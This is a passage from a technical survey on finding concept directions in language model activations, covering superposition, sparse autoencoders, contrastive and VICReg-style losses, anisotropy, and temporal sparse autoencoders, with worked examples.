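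To connect f(x) with underlying factors, one needs a model of how text arises. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, assume that discrete concepts c generate both the context and the next token, which are otherwise independent of each other. They conclude that

f(x) ≈ A·[log p(c|x)] + b,

where the bracket lists the log probability of every combination of concept values, given the context.

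If the only concept is whether a text is French or English, f(x) moves along a single line as the evidence changes. Its position depends on the log odds of French, which are 0 when the probability of French is 0.5, 2.2 at 0.9 and 4.6 at 0.99. If two concepts are independent given the context, the log probability of a combination is the sum of one term per concept, so each concept contributes its own direction. The vector therefore encodes how strongly the context supports a concept, which is not quite the same as the concept's value.

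The theorem again covers only the final layer and needs a diversity condition. It also assumes that the context and next token together almost determine the concepts, and that the probabilities of the concepts barely depend on which of the chosen tokens comes next. The last assumption is awkward because A is built from the differences in those probabilities between tokens, so making the differences small shrinks both the neglected error and the term that the theorem keeps. Also, 20 binary concepts have about a million combinations, far more than f(x) has coordinates, so A may lose information.

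Liu and colleagues tested the theorem indirectly, using word pairs for 27 binary concepts in the Llama, Pythia and DeepSeek model families. For each concept, they compared the difference between the paired vectors with the weights of a linear classifier. The two nearly matched for the same concept and were nearly perpendicular for different concepts. This supports the theorem only weakly, because the classifiers were trained on the same pairs and random directions in thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular.

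None of these theorems fixes the axes, so a further criterion has to choose among the linear maps.

### Concepts as directions

Most work on activations concerns earlier layers and starts from the linear representation hypothesis. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) formulate it as follows: each feature i, a property of the input, has a fixed direction Wᵢ, and the activation is the sum

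a = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …,

where xᵢ is the feature's strength. The features themselves can be complicated functions of the text. One reason to expect this format is that the next layer begins by taking weighted sums, so it can read such a feature in one step.

The directions don't have to line up with the coordinates. The main activations of a language model, which each layer reads and adds to, have no preferred axes, because the weights that read them could undo any invertible linear map applied to them.

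Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, in which all features are directions, from a weak one, in which some are. The weak version is almost impossible to refute, so they propose testing one feature at a time, in a stated model, layer and dataset. They also treat whether a linear probe can read a feature and whether the model uses it as separate questions.

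How separated a feature appears can depend on how it is defined. In a model trained on the moves of the board game Othello, linear probes were only 62–75% accurate when they classified pieces as black or white, but 99% accurate when they classified them as "my piece" or "your piece". Other studies in the survey found directions for sentiment, truthfulness, political perspective and geographic location. Relations such as country and capital tended to be linear if the two names often occurred together in the training data, while relations whose names occurred together less often, such as company and chief executive, tended not to be.

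The theory's proofs apply to the last layer, but probes and steering usually work best near the middle, for instance at layer 15 of 28. Lee and colleagues list the reason for this difference as an open problem.

### More features than dimensions

A model with a few thousand coordinates per activation may need to represent far more features than that. Superposition is the idea that it does so with directions that overlap slightly. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in a small network that compresses five features x into two coordinates and then reconstructs them:

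h = Wx, y = max(0, Wᵀh + b).

When all the features were usually active, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features in two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon.

The pentagon shows why this requires rare features. If only feature 1 is active, with strength 1, the readings along the five directions are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. Adding a bias of −0.31 and setting negative values to zero leaves 0.69 for feature 1 and zero for the others. But if features 1 and 3 are both active with strength 1, the reading for each is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, which becomes zero after the same steps. Feature 2, which lies between them, is inactive, but its reading is 0.62, so its output is 0.31.

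High-dimensional activations have room for many more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) finds that exponentially many features can fit even when a linear readout has to recover each of them.

Superposition means that not every feature can have its own coordinate. It also violates an assumption of most of the recovery theorems for contrastive losses and VICReg, namely that the encoder has at least as many outputs as there are factors.

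### How a sparse autoencoder chooses directions

A sparse autoencoder gets around this by rewriting the activation a as a much longer vector s that is mostly zero. In the form that *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives, with max(0, ·) as the nonlinearity, it computes

s = max(0, W_enc a + b_enc), â = W_dec s + b_dec.

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one learned feature, and the entries of s are the features' strengths. A common loss is

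|a − â|² + λ Σᵢ |sᵢ|.

The first term penalizes reconstruction error and the second keeps few features active. The columns usually have length 1, because otherwise the network could halve every strength and double every column, which would lower the penalty without changing the output. The penalty also makes strengths too small. For one feature with true strength 1, the loss (1 − s)² + λs is lowest at s = 1 − λ/2, or 0.9 for λ = 0.2. Some versions avoid this by replacing the penalty with a fixed limit on the number of active features.

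Without the sparsity term and the nonlinearity, principal component analysis would minimise the reconstruction loss, as *Position* (2025) notes. Its coordinates are uncorrelated and ordered by variance, but they need not match any concept.

In the VICReg example, the loss was the same for the square of embeddings with corners at (±0.87, ±0.87) and for its rotated version, with corners at (±1.22, 0) and (0, ±1.22). The sum of absolute values is 1.73 at each original corner but 1.22 at each rotated one, so adding a sparsity penalty selects the rotated version, where only one coordinate is nonzero at a time. For a Gaussian cloud with equal variance in every direction, the average sum is the same for every rotation, so the penalty can't distinguish between them. Sparsity can therefore identify the true features only if those features are sparse.

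This is essentially linear ICA, which can succeed where nonlinear ICA cannot. If the linear representation hypothesis holds, the language model has already undone the nonlinear part of the mixing. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that one sparse autoencoder algorithm recovers all the features under a specific statistical model, even when there are more features than dimensions.

Features that often occur together are harder to separate. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives the example of purple, at (1, 1), as the sum of a red and a blue feature. This encoding adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty, whereas a separate unit direction for purple adds only 1.41. If purple is common enough, the penalty favours adding a purple feature, even if the model treats red and blue as separate concepts.

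Concepts in text depend on one another, and Liu and colleagues suspect that sparsity alone is not enough to separate them. They trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder on final-layer activations from three Pythia models. For each of 27 concepts, they found the feature that best matched a linear probe's estimate of the concept's probability. The average correlation between the feature and the estimate stayed below 0.8 for all four kinds.

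### Days of the week

Some features need more than one dimension. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in one circle and the months in another. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles for calendar arithmetic. On a circle of seven days, "two days later" is a turn of about 103 degrees, which changes both coordinates of the plane. The weekday is therefore one factor in a two-dimensional block, much like the rotation of an object.

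A sparsity penalty tends to break up such a block. With one feature per weekday, the penalty for a point on a circle of radius 1 is 1, whereas with features along two perpendicular axes it is |cos θ| + |sin θ|, which averages 1.27 around the circle. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) also found curved arrangements for age, temperature and colour in Llama-3.1-8B. Sparse autoencoders partly captured each curve with a small group of features and partly divided it into segments, with redundant features. Many different sets of features can cover the same curve, which may also explain why separate training runs find different dictionaries.

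It is less clear whether the points between the days mean anything. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, drew a smooth curve through the average activations for the seven days and moved activations along it in equal steps. At layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B, the output barely changed near each day and changed quickly in between, as if the model had seven separate states. At layer 28, close to the output, the change was smoother. Bhalla and colleagues also found smooth changes when moving between days, so the choice of layer may explain part of the disagreement.

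If the curve represented continuous time, late Monday should lie between Monday and Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues tested this with sentences that combined 22 clock times with the seven days. The time moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", shifted it by similar amounts. Almost all the variation between hours (99.8%) lay outside the plane of the weekdays.

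They then changed the activation for the day in sentences where the model had to predict an hour. Moving it around the circle had almost no effect on the predicted hour. They also took the difference between "early" and "late" and removed the part that lay in the weekday plane. An equally large step along the remaining direction shifted the prediction by one to two hours. Next-token prediction had already produced nearly perpendicular subspaces for these two factors, and at least the direction for time of day gave some independent control.

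## What would have to change to apply these losses to language model activations?

Next-token prediction gives many concepts their own directions in a language model's activations, but a researcher without labels does not know which directions these are. Pairs of activations that share some concepts and differ in others could help to find them, much as pairs of images help an image encoder. The usual method for photographs would have to change, because we cannot crop or recolour an activation, the network that produces it is already trained, and some of its coordinates vary much more than others.

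### Pairs of texts

A pair of activations can come from two tokens of one text or from two related texts. In the table below, a leak is any unintended similarity or difference between the two views.

| Pair | Stays fixed | Changes | Leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjacent tokens | topic, language, author, some syntax | the word and its part of speech | the earlier word, which the later activation can contain |
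| Distant tokens of one document | topic, language, genre | words, syntax, the point under discussion | recurring names and formatting |
| Paraphrases | meaning | wording, word order | rare words that both versions keep |
| Translations | meaning | language, script, word order | names and numbers |
| Same content in another persona or format | the facts or the request | tone, layout | claims that only one persona would make |
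| Edited counterfactuals | everything except one factor | that factor | whatever has to change along with it |

Adjacent tokens are the easiest pairs to get because any text supplies them. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) state the assumption behind using these pairs, which is that high-level factors such as topic and intent stay nearly constant through a passage, while low-level factors such as a word's grammatical gender belong to a single token.

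The distance between the paired tokens also matters. In one comparison on the small model Pythia-160M, pairing each token with a random one fewer than 25 tokens back, instead of the previous token, made probes more accurate at identifying which exam question a token came from (by 0.11) and less accurate at identifying its part of speech (by 0.10). Accuracy on the subject area barely changed. Neighbouring tokens probably share some syntax, which the loss then treats as content, while over longer distances it treats syntax as style.

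Information leaks between adjacent tokens through attention. A language model computes each activation from all the tokens so far, so the later activation can contain information about the earlier word, and an encoder trained with a contrastive loss can match the two by that word alone. CPC had a similar shortcut when its targets overlapped with audio already in its context. Information can also persist after the topic changes. When Bhalla and colleagues spliced together unrelated texts, including a letter by Charles Darwin and a mathematics question, some features of one text stayed active in the next.

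Paraphrases and translations do not line up token by token, so researchers compare whole sentences, using either the last token's activation or the average over all tokens. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) used 1,012 sentences in ten languages to compare four measures of how far a model shares its representations between languages. All four correlated, at about 0.33 to 0.41, with the overlap between the languages' tokens. This suggests that shared names, numbers and word pieces account for some of the similarity between translations.

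Edited counterfactuals come closest to the theory of von Kügelgen and colleagues, who treat the second view as what the item would have been if only its style had been different. Changing a sentence from past to present tense fits this description fairly well, but moving a story from 1820 to 2020 does not, because the date influences the characters' transport, jobs and vocabulary. A natural rewrite changes all of these together, while a minimal edit that changes only the date produces a text that nobody would write. Editing both members of a pair separately adds variety, because the two then differ in every factor that either edit changed.

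### Negatives and batches

The negatives for InfoNCE would most naturally be activations from other documents, and the topic alone is enough to reject most of these, just as the speaker's voice was in CPC. If there are 1,000 equally common topics and every activation reveals its topic, then with 256 candidates the topic alone lowers the loss from 5.5 nats to about 0.17. A larger batch helps because more negatives share the positive's topic by chance. With 8,192 candidates, about eight negatives do, and the topic alone leaves a loss of about 2.2 nats.

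Drawing negatives from the same document removes this shortcut. The encoder must then use what varies within a document, but the loss no longer rewards it for representing the topic. The choice of negatives therefore depends on which factors the researcher wants the encoder to represent.

VICReg has no negatives, but the composition of each batch has a similar effect. If a whole batch comes from one document, a coordinate that encodes the topic is constant and incurs the full variance penalty. If every item comes from a different document, encoding the topic is an easy way to satisfy both the variance and invariance terms.

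### A linear map on a frozen model

Because the language model stays frozen, the loss trains only a small map that takes the activation as input. The map can select and rearrange the information the activation contains about the text, but cannot add to it. Researchers discard VICReg's expander after training, but discarding this map would leave only the original activation, so they have to use the map's output. This has the advantage that the theorems apply to that output.

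The simplest case is a linear map, y = Wᵀx. To make it solvable by hand, replace VICReg's variance and covariance penalties with the strict condition that the outputs have identity covariance, and minimise the invariance term

E|Wᵀ(x − x′)|².

Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the activations and D that of the differences x − x′. For a single output wᵀx, the task is to make wᵀDw as small as possible while wᵀΣw = 1. The solutions satisfy

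Dw = λΣw,

which is a generalised eigenvalue problem. The eigenvalue λ is the mean squared difference between the two views' outputs, so the best k outputs are those with the k smallest eigenvalues.

As an example, let the activation have two coordinates that mix a content factor c and a style factor s:

x = (c + s, c − s).

Both factors have mean 0 and variance 1 and are independent. The second view has the same c but a freshly drawn s′. Each coordinate has variance 1 + 1 = 2, and the covariance of the two is Var(c) − Var(s) = 0, so Σ = 2I. The difference between the views is (s − s′, −(s − s′)), and s − s′ has variance 2, so

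D = [[2, −2], [−2, 2]].

Multiplying D by (1, 1) gives (0, 0), so this eigenvector has eigenvalue 0. Multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (4, −4), which is 2 · Σ(1, −1), so the other eigenvalue is 2. The first eigenvector, rescaled to give an output of variance 1, is (½, ½). Its output is

½(c + s) + ½(c − s) = c.

The method has recovered the content without labels, although Σ alone gave no hint of the right direction.

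This calculation is older than VICReg. Slow feature analysis looks for functions of a signal that change as slowly as possible over time, and requires their outputs to have mean 0, variance 1 and no correlation with one another (*Robustifying automatic speech recognition by extracting slowly varying features*, 2021). In the linear case it solves the same eigenvalue problem, with the signal's rate of change in place of x − x′, and keeps the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues. *What is the relation between Slow Feature Analysis and the Successor Representation?* (2024) gives this form and notes that adding products and powers of the inputs extends it to nonlinear functions. Linear VICReg on adjacent tokens is thus close to slow feature analysis with penalties instead of strict conditions.

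### How stable a factor has to be

Few factors stay exactly fixed or change completely. Let x = Az, where A is an invertible matrix and the factors zᵢ are uncorrelated with variance 1. Factor i has correlation ρᵢ between the views, and different factors are uncorrelated across views too. Since

E(zᵢ − z′ᵢ)² = 1 + 1 − 2ρᵢ = 2(1 − ρᵢ),

the two matrices are Σ = AAᵀ and D = A·diag(2(1 − ρᵢ))·Aᵀ. Now let w be the vector whose output wᵀx is zᵢ, so that Aᵀw = eᵢ, the vector with a 1 in place i and 0 elsewhere. Then

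Dw = 2(1 − ρᵢ)Aeᵢ = 2(1 − ρᵢ)Σw.

Each factor is therefore a solution with eigenvalue 2(1 − ρᵢ), which is 0 for a content factor that stays exactly the same and 2 for a style factor that is redrawn independently. If all the ρᵢ differ, the eigenvectors separate the factors, up to sign.

Factors with equal ρ stay mixed, because any combination of eigenvectors with the same eigenvalue is another eigenvector. Suppose topic and sentiment both have a correlation of 0.9 between translations. Then topic, sentiment and any mixture of the two all have an eigenvalue of 0.2. A second kind of pair can separate them. If two passages from one article have a correlation of 0.9 in topic but only 0.3 in sentiment, the eigenvalues for those pairs are 0.2 for topic and 1.4 for sentiment.

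The nonlinear theorem for AnInfoNCE has the same limit, since a rotation can still mix factors that have equal weights. Rusak and colleagues also prove a version for training on several kinds of pairs, with one shared encoder and separate learned weights for each kind. With suitable pairs, this can recover the factors up to their order, though they doubt that practitioners can easily design such sets of pairs.

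VICReg's loss makes less use of unequal ρ than the eigenvectors do, because rotating uncorrelated outputs of variance 1 leaves it unchanged. With two outputs, the loss is therefore the same for the separated code (c, s) as for the original activation divided by √2, although with one output, minimizing it would recover c. One remedy is to solve the eigenvalue problem on the trained outputs. Another is to weight the outputs' mean squared differences unequally. These differences are 0 and 2 for the separated code, and 1 and 1 for the rescaled activation. With weights of 2 and 1, the weighted sum is 2 · 0 + 1 · 2 = 2 for the separated code and 2 · 1 + 1 · 1 = 3 for the rescaled activation.

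Edited counterfactuals require using the opposite end of the spectrum. If only factor i changes, every difference x − x′ lies along column i of A. The edited factor then has the only non-zero eigenvalue, and the other factors all have eigenvalue 0 and stay mixed. Contrastive activation addition, on which *SLAM* (2026) bases its steering directions, is a simpler relative of this method. It takes the mean difference between the activations of two contrasting sets of texts.

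### Unequal variances

Activations are anisotropic, meaning they do not spread evenly in all directions. Holmström and colleagues measured this in 21 models, using the average cosine between random activations and the number of principal components needed to hold 98% of the variance. Here are four of the models, each at a layer where the languages mix most.

| Model | Average cosine | Components for 98% of variance |
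|---|---|---|
| XGLM-4.5B | 0.90 | 1,702 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 0.95 | 2 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.99 | 3,477 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.99 | 2 |

The table shows two separate problems. OPT's activations vary in thousands of directions, but they share a large offset, so they all point nearly the same way and their cosines are uninformative. At a temperature of 0.1, a random negative with cosine 0.99 scores e^(−0.1), or about 90%, of what a perfect match scores. Subtracting the mean activation fixes this. It does not fix Qwen3-8B, whose problem is in the principal components, because those already describe variation around the mean.

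Concentrated variance often comes from massive activations. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes these as extreme, nearly constant values in a few coordinates, mostly at a text's first token or at delimiters. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), the coordinates are always the same and the values depend little on the input. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but at most 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. In models with such outliers in their middle layers, one or two components explained 50–90% of the variance there, while models without them needed hundreds.

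A few tokens are enough to cause this. In a batch of 2,048 tokens, a coordinate that equals 8,000 for four tokens and 0 for the rest has a variance of about 125,000. If 2,303 other coordinates each have variance 1, that coordinate accounts for 98% of the total variance.

Outliers can also look like content shared by the two views. When both views are first tokens, or neither is, the outlier coordinate matches perfectly across the pair and has an eigenvalue near 0. Averaging over a sentence can make sentence length dominate the result, because a first-token value of 8,000 adds 400 to the average of a 20-token sentence but 200 to that of a 40-token one. Leaving out first tokens and delimiters avoids much of this.

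In principle, unequal variances do not affect the linear solution. Replacing x by Bx, with B invertible, turns Σ into BΣBᵀ and D into BDBᵀ, and the eigenvalues and outputs stay the same. But unequal variances can slow training by gradient descent. If two directions in Qwen3-8B's activations share 98% of the variance equally and the other 4,094 share 2%, a typical minor direction has about 1/100,000 of the variance of a leading one. The map's weights on the minor direction must then be about 300 times as large to produce an output of variance 1, and a map that starts with small weights may take very long to reach that size.

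Keeping only the leading components would avoid such large weights but could discard the factor of interest. Holmström and colleagues trained probes to identify the language of a text in BLOOM-7.1B, Qwen3 and SmolLM3, at the layers where the languages were most mixed. Accuracy was at chance on the leading components and 96–99% on the remaining ones. Whitening the activations before training is safer. It rescales every direction to variance 1, which also amplifies noise, so directions with extremely little variance need a lower limit on their estimated variance.

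The amount of concentration also depends on the layer. Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models*, measured it with the participation ratio

(Σvᵢ)² / (K Σvᵢ²),

where v₁, …, v_K are the variances along the principal components. Without the division by K, this counts the directions in effective use. Two components with 49% of the variance each give about 2.1, even if thousands of others share the remaining 2%. In all eight models tested, the ratio had a low point in the middle layers. Probes and steering tend to work best near the middle, so the most useful layers may also be the most awkward for these losses.

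The spread of activations also varies between texts. *On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models* (Li, Li et al., 2025) compared 100,000 passages and found that final-layer activations were further apart in cosine distance for passages that the model predicted well. The relationship was weak or absent in early layers. In a contrastive loss that compares raw cosines, negatives from hard-to-predict text are therefore closer together for reasons unrelated to the concepts they share.

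### How many tokens the covariance term needs

VICReg estimates covariances from one batch, and chance correlations make its covariance term positive even for perfectly independent features. To find the expected value, take two independent coordinates with variance 1 and a batch of n independent items. If we hold the first coordinate's values aᵢ fixed, with mean ā, the sample covariance is

C = Σᵢ (aᵢ − ā) bᵢ / (n − 1).

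This is a weighted sum of the second coordinate's values bᵢ. Its variance is Σᵢ (aᵢ − ā)² / (n − 1)², and the numerator averages n − 1, so

E[C²] = 1/(n − 1).

The covariance matrix of d coordinates has d(d − 1) entries off the diagonal. VICReg adds up their squares and divides by d, which gives an expected penalty of

(d − 1)/(n − 1).

Activations of Gemma-2-2B have 2,304 coordinates, and Bardes and colleagues used batches of 2,048 images. For a map with 2,304 outputs and a batch of 2,048, the noise floor is 2,303/2,047, or about 1.1, so a penalty of 1.1 would be consistent with uncorrelated outputs.

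VICReg can train despite this floor. It worked in the original image experiments, where the embeddings had 8,192 dimensions and the floor was 4.0, because real correlations push in the same direction in every batch while chance correlations do not. But it is hard to tell from a single batch whether two particular coordinates are correlated. A pair with a correlation of 0.5 adds only 2 · 0.5²/2,304 = 0.0002 to the penalty, while the penalty for independent Gaussian features fluctuates by about 0.002 from batch to batch.

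The calculation assumes independent items, and tokens in a document are not independent. *Priors in Time* (2025) found that activations correlate strongly with the recent context and that their statistics change over the course of a text. Suppose the batch is one continuous text, and each feature's correlation with its own value k tokens earlier is 0.9ᵏ. The variance of C then grows by a factor of

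(1 + 0.9²)/(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 9.5,

which raises the floor to about 10.7. The extreme case is a batch of 16 documents, each with 128 tokens, and features that never change within a document. It has only 16 independent values per feature, and the floor is about 135.

Batches should therefore contain one pair from each of many documents. Bhalla and colleagues do something similar by shuffling adjacent-token pairs before forming batches. Using fewer outputs also helps, since with the same 2,048 independent tokens, the floor for 64 uncorrelated outputs is only 0.03.

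### Can different concepts produce the same activation?

The theorems of Zimmermann and colleagues and of von Kügelgen and colleagues require that different settings of the factors never produce the same observation. This seems to hold for whole texts, since *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) reports that a model gives different texts different activations. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) adds that a model cannot give different activations to all arbitrary input vectors, because some transformer operations map different inputs to the same output. In practice, it does so for real text.

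The theorems require more than this, because they concern the factors behind the text. For example, "Great, thanks" can be sincere or sarcastic, and if the context does not show which, it cannot be determined from the activation either.

Superposition is also a problem because different combinations of features can produce the same activation vector. In the pentagon of five features in two dimensions, features 1 and 3 at strength 1 add up to the same vector as feature 2 alone at strength 0.62, so no encoder, linear or not, can tell these cases apart.

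Sparsity can restore uniqueness. If at most k features are active at once and any 2k feature directions are linearly independent, two different combinations of features never produce the same activation. The pentagon meets this condition for k = 1. Neither InfoNCE nor VICReg has a term that favours sparse codes, so a researcher who wants all the features has to add a sparsity constraint and use more outputs than the activation has coordinates. The alternative is to look for only a few stable factors and accept some interference from the rest.

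### Discrete and rare concepts

Most of the recovery theorems also assume continuous factors, but tense, language and many other properties of text take only a few values. The content–style proof doesn't work for these factors because one step relies on smooth changes. The LeJEPA theorem doesn't apply to them either, because it requires Gaussian factors, which are continuous. The linear result still holds because it uses only variances and correlations.

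With discrete factors, a flexible nonlinear map can do worse than a linear one. Suppose three independent factors b₁, b₂ and b₃ each equal 1 or −1 with equal probability, and have correlations of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7 between the views. The product b₁b₂ has variance 1, is uncorrelated with all three factors, and has a correlation of 0.9 · 0.9 = 0.81 between the views. This is higher than the 0.7 for b₃, so a nonlinear map with three outputs would keep b₁, b₂ and their product and drop b₃. A linear map cannot form the product unless the language model already represents it.

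VICReg's variance term penalises a coordinate that represents a rare concept, even if the coordinate is perfectly accurate. A feature that is active for one token in 10,000 is absent from 81% of batches of 2,048 independent tokens, and its coordinate has zero variance in each of those batches. Estimating variances over many batches would reduce the problem, as would choosing texts in which the concept is more common.

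### Correlated concepts

Zimmermann and colleagues' first theorem, the LeJEPA theorem and the theorem on pairs with k changed factors all restrict how the factors may depend on one another. Factors in text do depend on one another. For example, topic predicts vocabulary, and formality predicts sentence length. The content–style theorem allows such dependence, but VICReg's covariance term penalizes correlated outputs.

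To see the effect, let style depend on content in the earlier example:

s = 0.6c + 0.8e,

where e has variance 1, is independent of c and is drawn afresh for the second view. The linear method still recovers c, with eigenvalue 0. Its other output must be uncorrelated with c, so it is e and not s. The content is correct, but the style output contains only the part of the style that the content does not determine, and its correlation with s is 0.8.

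If edited pairs change s while c stays fixed, the differences x − x′ show the direction in which s alone moves the activation. That direction is useful for steering, even though no pair of uncorrelated outputs can equal c and s.

Correlated concepts are also a problem for the content–style theorem, because it requires every combination of factor values to have some chance of occurring. For example, very few legal contracts are written in rhyme. Edited or generated texts can supply these rare combinations, but the language model may process unusual text differently.

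### An unknown number of content factors

The content–style theorem also requires knowing the number of content factors, which nobody knows for text. In simulations by von Kügelgen and colleagues, an encoder with too few outputs learned a mixture of the content factors, and one with too many encoded style in the spare outputs.

With the linear method, the researcher can compute all the eigenvalues and count those near zero, but this requires many pairs. For the 1,012 sentences of Holmström and colleagues in two languages, and activations of 2,304 coordinates, the differences x − x′ span at most 1,012 dimensions. The sampled pairs do not differ at all in at least 1,292 directions, so these directions look like perfect content whatever they represent. The researcher should therefore measure each output's ρ on new pairs.

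Even accurate values of ρ may not show a clear gap between content and style, because factors vary in how stable they are. A document's language rarely changes, its topic drifts, and its tone can shift within a paragraph. Any cutoff is then a choice about how stable a factor must be to count as content, and the researcher can report ρ for each output instead of a count of content factors.

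## What have such losses found in language model activations so far?

The most direct use of a contrastive loss on activations is the temporal sparse autoencoder (T-SAE), which Bhalla and colleagues trained on pairs of adjacent tokens. One part of its dictionary is meant to hold whatever stays the same from token to token.

### How a temporal sparse autoencoder works

Bhalla and colleagues assume that a speaker chooses each token τₜ based on the earlier tokens, the stable high-level factors hₜ and the fast-changing low-level factors lₜ:

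τₜ = φ(τ₁, …, τₜ₋₁, hₜ, lₜ).

The language model represents both kinds of factor in its activation, xₜ = g(hₜ, lₜ), where g is invertible. A further assumption is that the high-level factors hₜ alone determine the activation up to a small error.

The first 20% of the autoencoder's features are high-level and the other 80% are low-level. The reconstruction loss is

|x − x̂_high|² + |x − x̂_all|²,

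where x̂_high uses only the high-level features and x̂_all uses all of them. An earlier design, the Matryoshka sparse autoencoder, has a similar loss. The T-SAE adds a contrastive term for the high-level features zₜ. For a batch of N pairs, it is

−(1/N) Σᵢ log[ exp(s(zₜ⁽ⁱ⁾, zₜ₋₁⁽ⁱ⁾)) / Σⱼ exp(s(zₜ⁽ⁱ⁾, zₜ₋₁⁽ʲ⁾)) ],

plus the same expression with the two tokens' roles swapped, where s is cosine similarity. This is InfoNCE with the previous token as the positive and tokens from the other pairs as negatives.

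The contrastive term is weaker than a typical InfoNCE loss. The features are never negative, so s lies between 0 and 1, and the published formula has no temperature to magnify differences in s. In a batch of 1,000 pairs, the best possible encoder would have s = 1 for the positive and s = 0 for every negative, which gives exponentiated scores of e and 1. The positive's probability is then e/(e + 999), or 0.27%, compared with 0.1% for guessing, and the loss falls only from 6.9 to 5.9 nats. In effect, the term raises the average similarity of adjacent tokens and lowers that of unrelated ones, but it gives little extra weight to the negatives that are hardest to reject.

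The reconstruction loss also discourages separation, because its first term is lower when the high-level features reproduce the whole activation, including the part that changes at every token. Suppose an activation consists of a topic feature of strength 2 and a perpendicular syntax feature of strength 1, and the next token has the same topic but a different syntax feature. If the high-level block contains both features, the cosine between the two tokens is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. Dropping syntax from the block raises the cosine to 1, which lowers the two halves of the contrastive term by about 0.4 in total if we ignore the negatives. But dropping syntax also adds 1² = 1 to the reconstruction error, so keeping it gives the lower loss.

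This conflict doesn't arise in von Kügelgen and colleagues' content–style theorem because its loss has no reconstruction term. The high-level block of a T-SAE also has more than 3,000 features, so it has plenty of spare outputs for style.

### Probing for topic and syntax

Bhalla and colleagues trained T-SAEs on layer 8 of Pythia-160M and layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Each had about 16,000 features, with an average of 20 active per token. They compared the T-SAEs with a Matryoshka autoencoder, which had the same 20–80 split but no contrastive term, and with BatchTopK, a standard sparse autoencoder without a split.

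They then trained probes on tokens from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, to identify each token's part of speech, the question it came from, and that question's subject. T-SAEs did clearly better than both baselines on subject and question, with little or no loss on part of speech. The pattern was the same on Wikipedia and on web pages.

Besides the more distant pairs, the team tried three other changes to the method. The next table shows how they affected probe accuracy on Pythia when each probe could read five features.

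| Change to the T-SAE | Subject | Question | Part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance instead of the contrastive term | −0.07 | −0.10 | +0.01 |
| 50% of features high-level | +0.02 | +0.09 | −0.08 |
| 10% of features high-level | −0.01 | +0.01 | +0.01 |

The test in the first row is the closest to VICReg. It minimises |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|², VICReg's invariance term, but uses reconstruction instead of variance and covariance penalties to prevent collapse. Using negatives improved accuracy by 7 points on subject and 10 on question.

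The gain on question is weaker evidence than the gain on subject. The loss trains the high-level features to be similar within a text and different between texts, so they should help to tell questions apart. But the loss doesn't use the fact that two biology questions are related, and even treats them as negatives if they occur in the same batch. The gain on subject therefore shows that the features capture something more general than the identity of a text.

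The improvement came with little loss in reconstruction quality. In this table, smoothness is the largest change in an active feature between adjacent tokens, relative to the change in the activation and averaged over features. Lower values mean steadier features.

| Model | Autoencoder | Variance explained | Smoothness, high-level | Smoothness, low-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | T-SAE | 0.94 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
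| Pythia-160M | Matryoshka | 0.95 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Gemma-2-2B | T-SAE | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Matryoshka | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.12 |

BatchTopK explained 95% of the variance on Pythia and 76% on Gemma. All three methods scored similarly on an automated test of how well short descriptions predict when features are active.

### What each block still contains

Bhalla and colleagues also probed each block separately, because better probe results on the whole dictionary do not show that the two blocks hold different factors. The high-level block contained more information about subject and question than the low-level block, but information about part of speech was split equally between them. They attribute this equal split to the reconstruction loss, which is consistent with the calculation above.

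In the Matryoshka autoencoder, by comparison, the high-level block contained almost all the information that the probes could use, including syntax. The contrastive term therefore gave the low-level block a larger role in representing syntax, but did not remove syntax from the high-level block.

The low-level block also contains meaningful concepts. The paper's notation puts the high-level features first. If its feature numbers follow that order, at least seven of the 30 features it used for steering are low-level, including ones for vaccines, psychological concepts and the spread of cancer. A text may mention vaccines in only one sentence, so the concept can be meaningful without lasting from token to token. Conversely, one feature in the high-level range responds to "words related to Colorado or colon", which have similar spelling but unrelated meanings.

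Stability over time is thus only a rough guide to whether a feature is semantic. The experiment shows partial separation between lasting and quickly changing features, but does not test whether individual concepts within the high-level block are separate from one another.

### Preference data and steering

As a case study in safety, Bhalla and colleagues examined a dataset that Anthropic published for training models to be helpful and harmless. Each item contains two replies to a prompt, one chosen by a human annotator and one rejected. Bhalla and colleagues compared each feature's average strength in the chosen and rejected replies.

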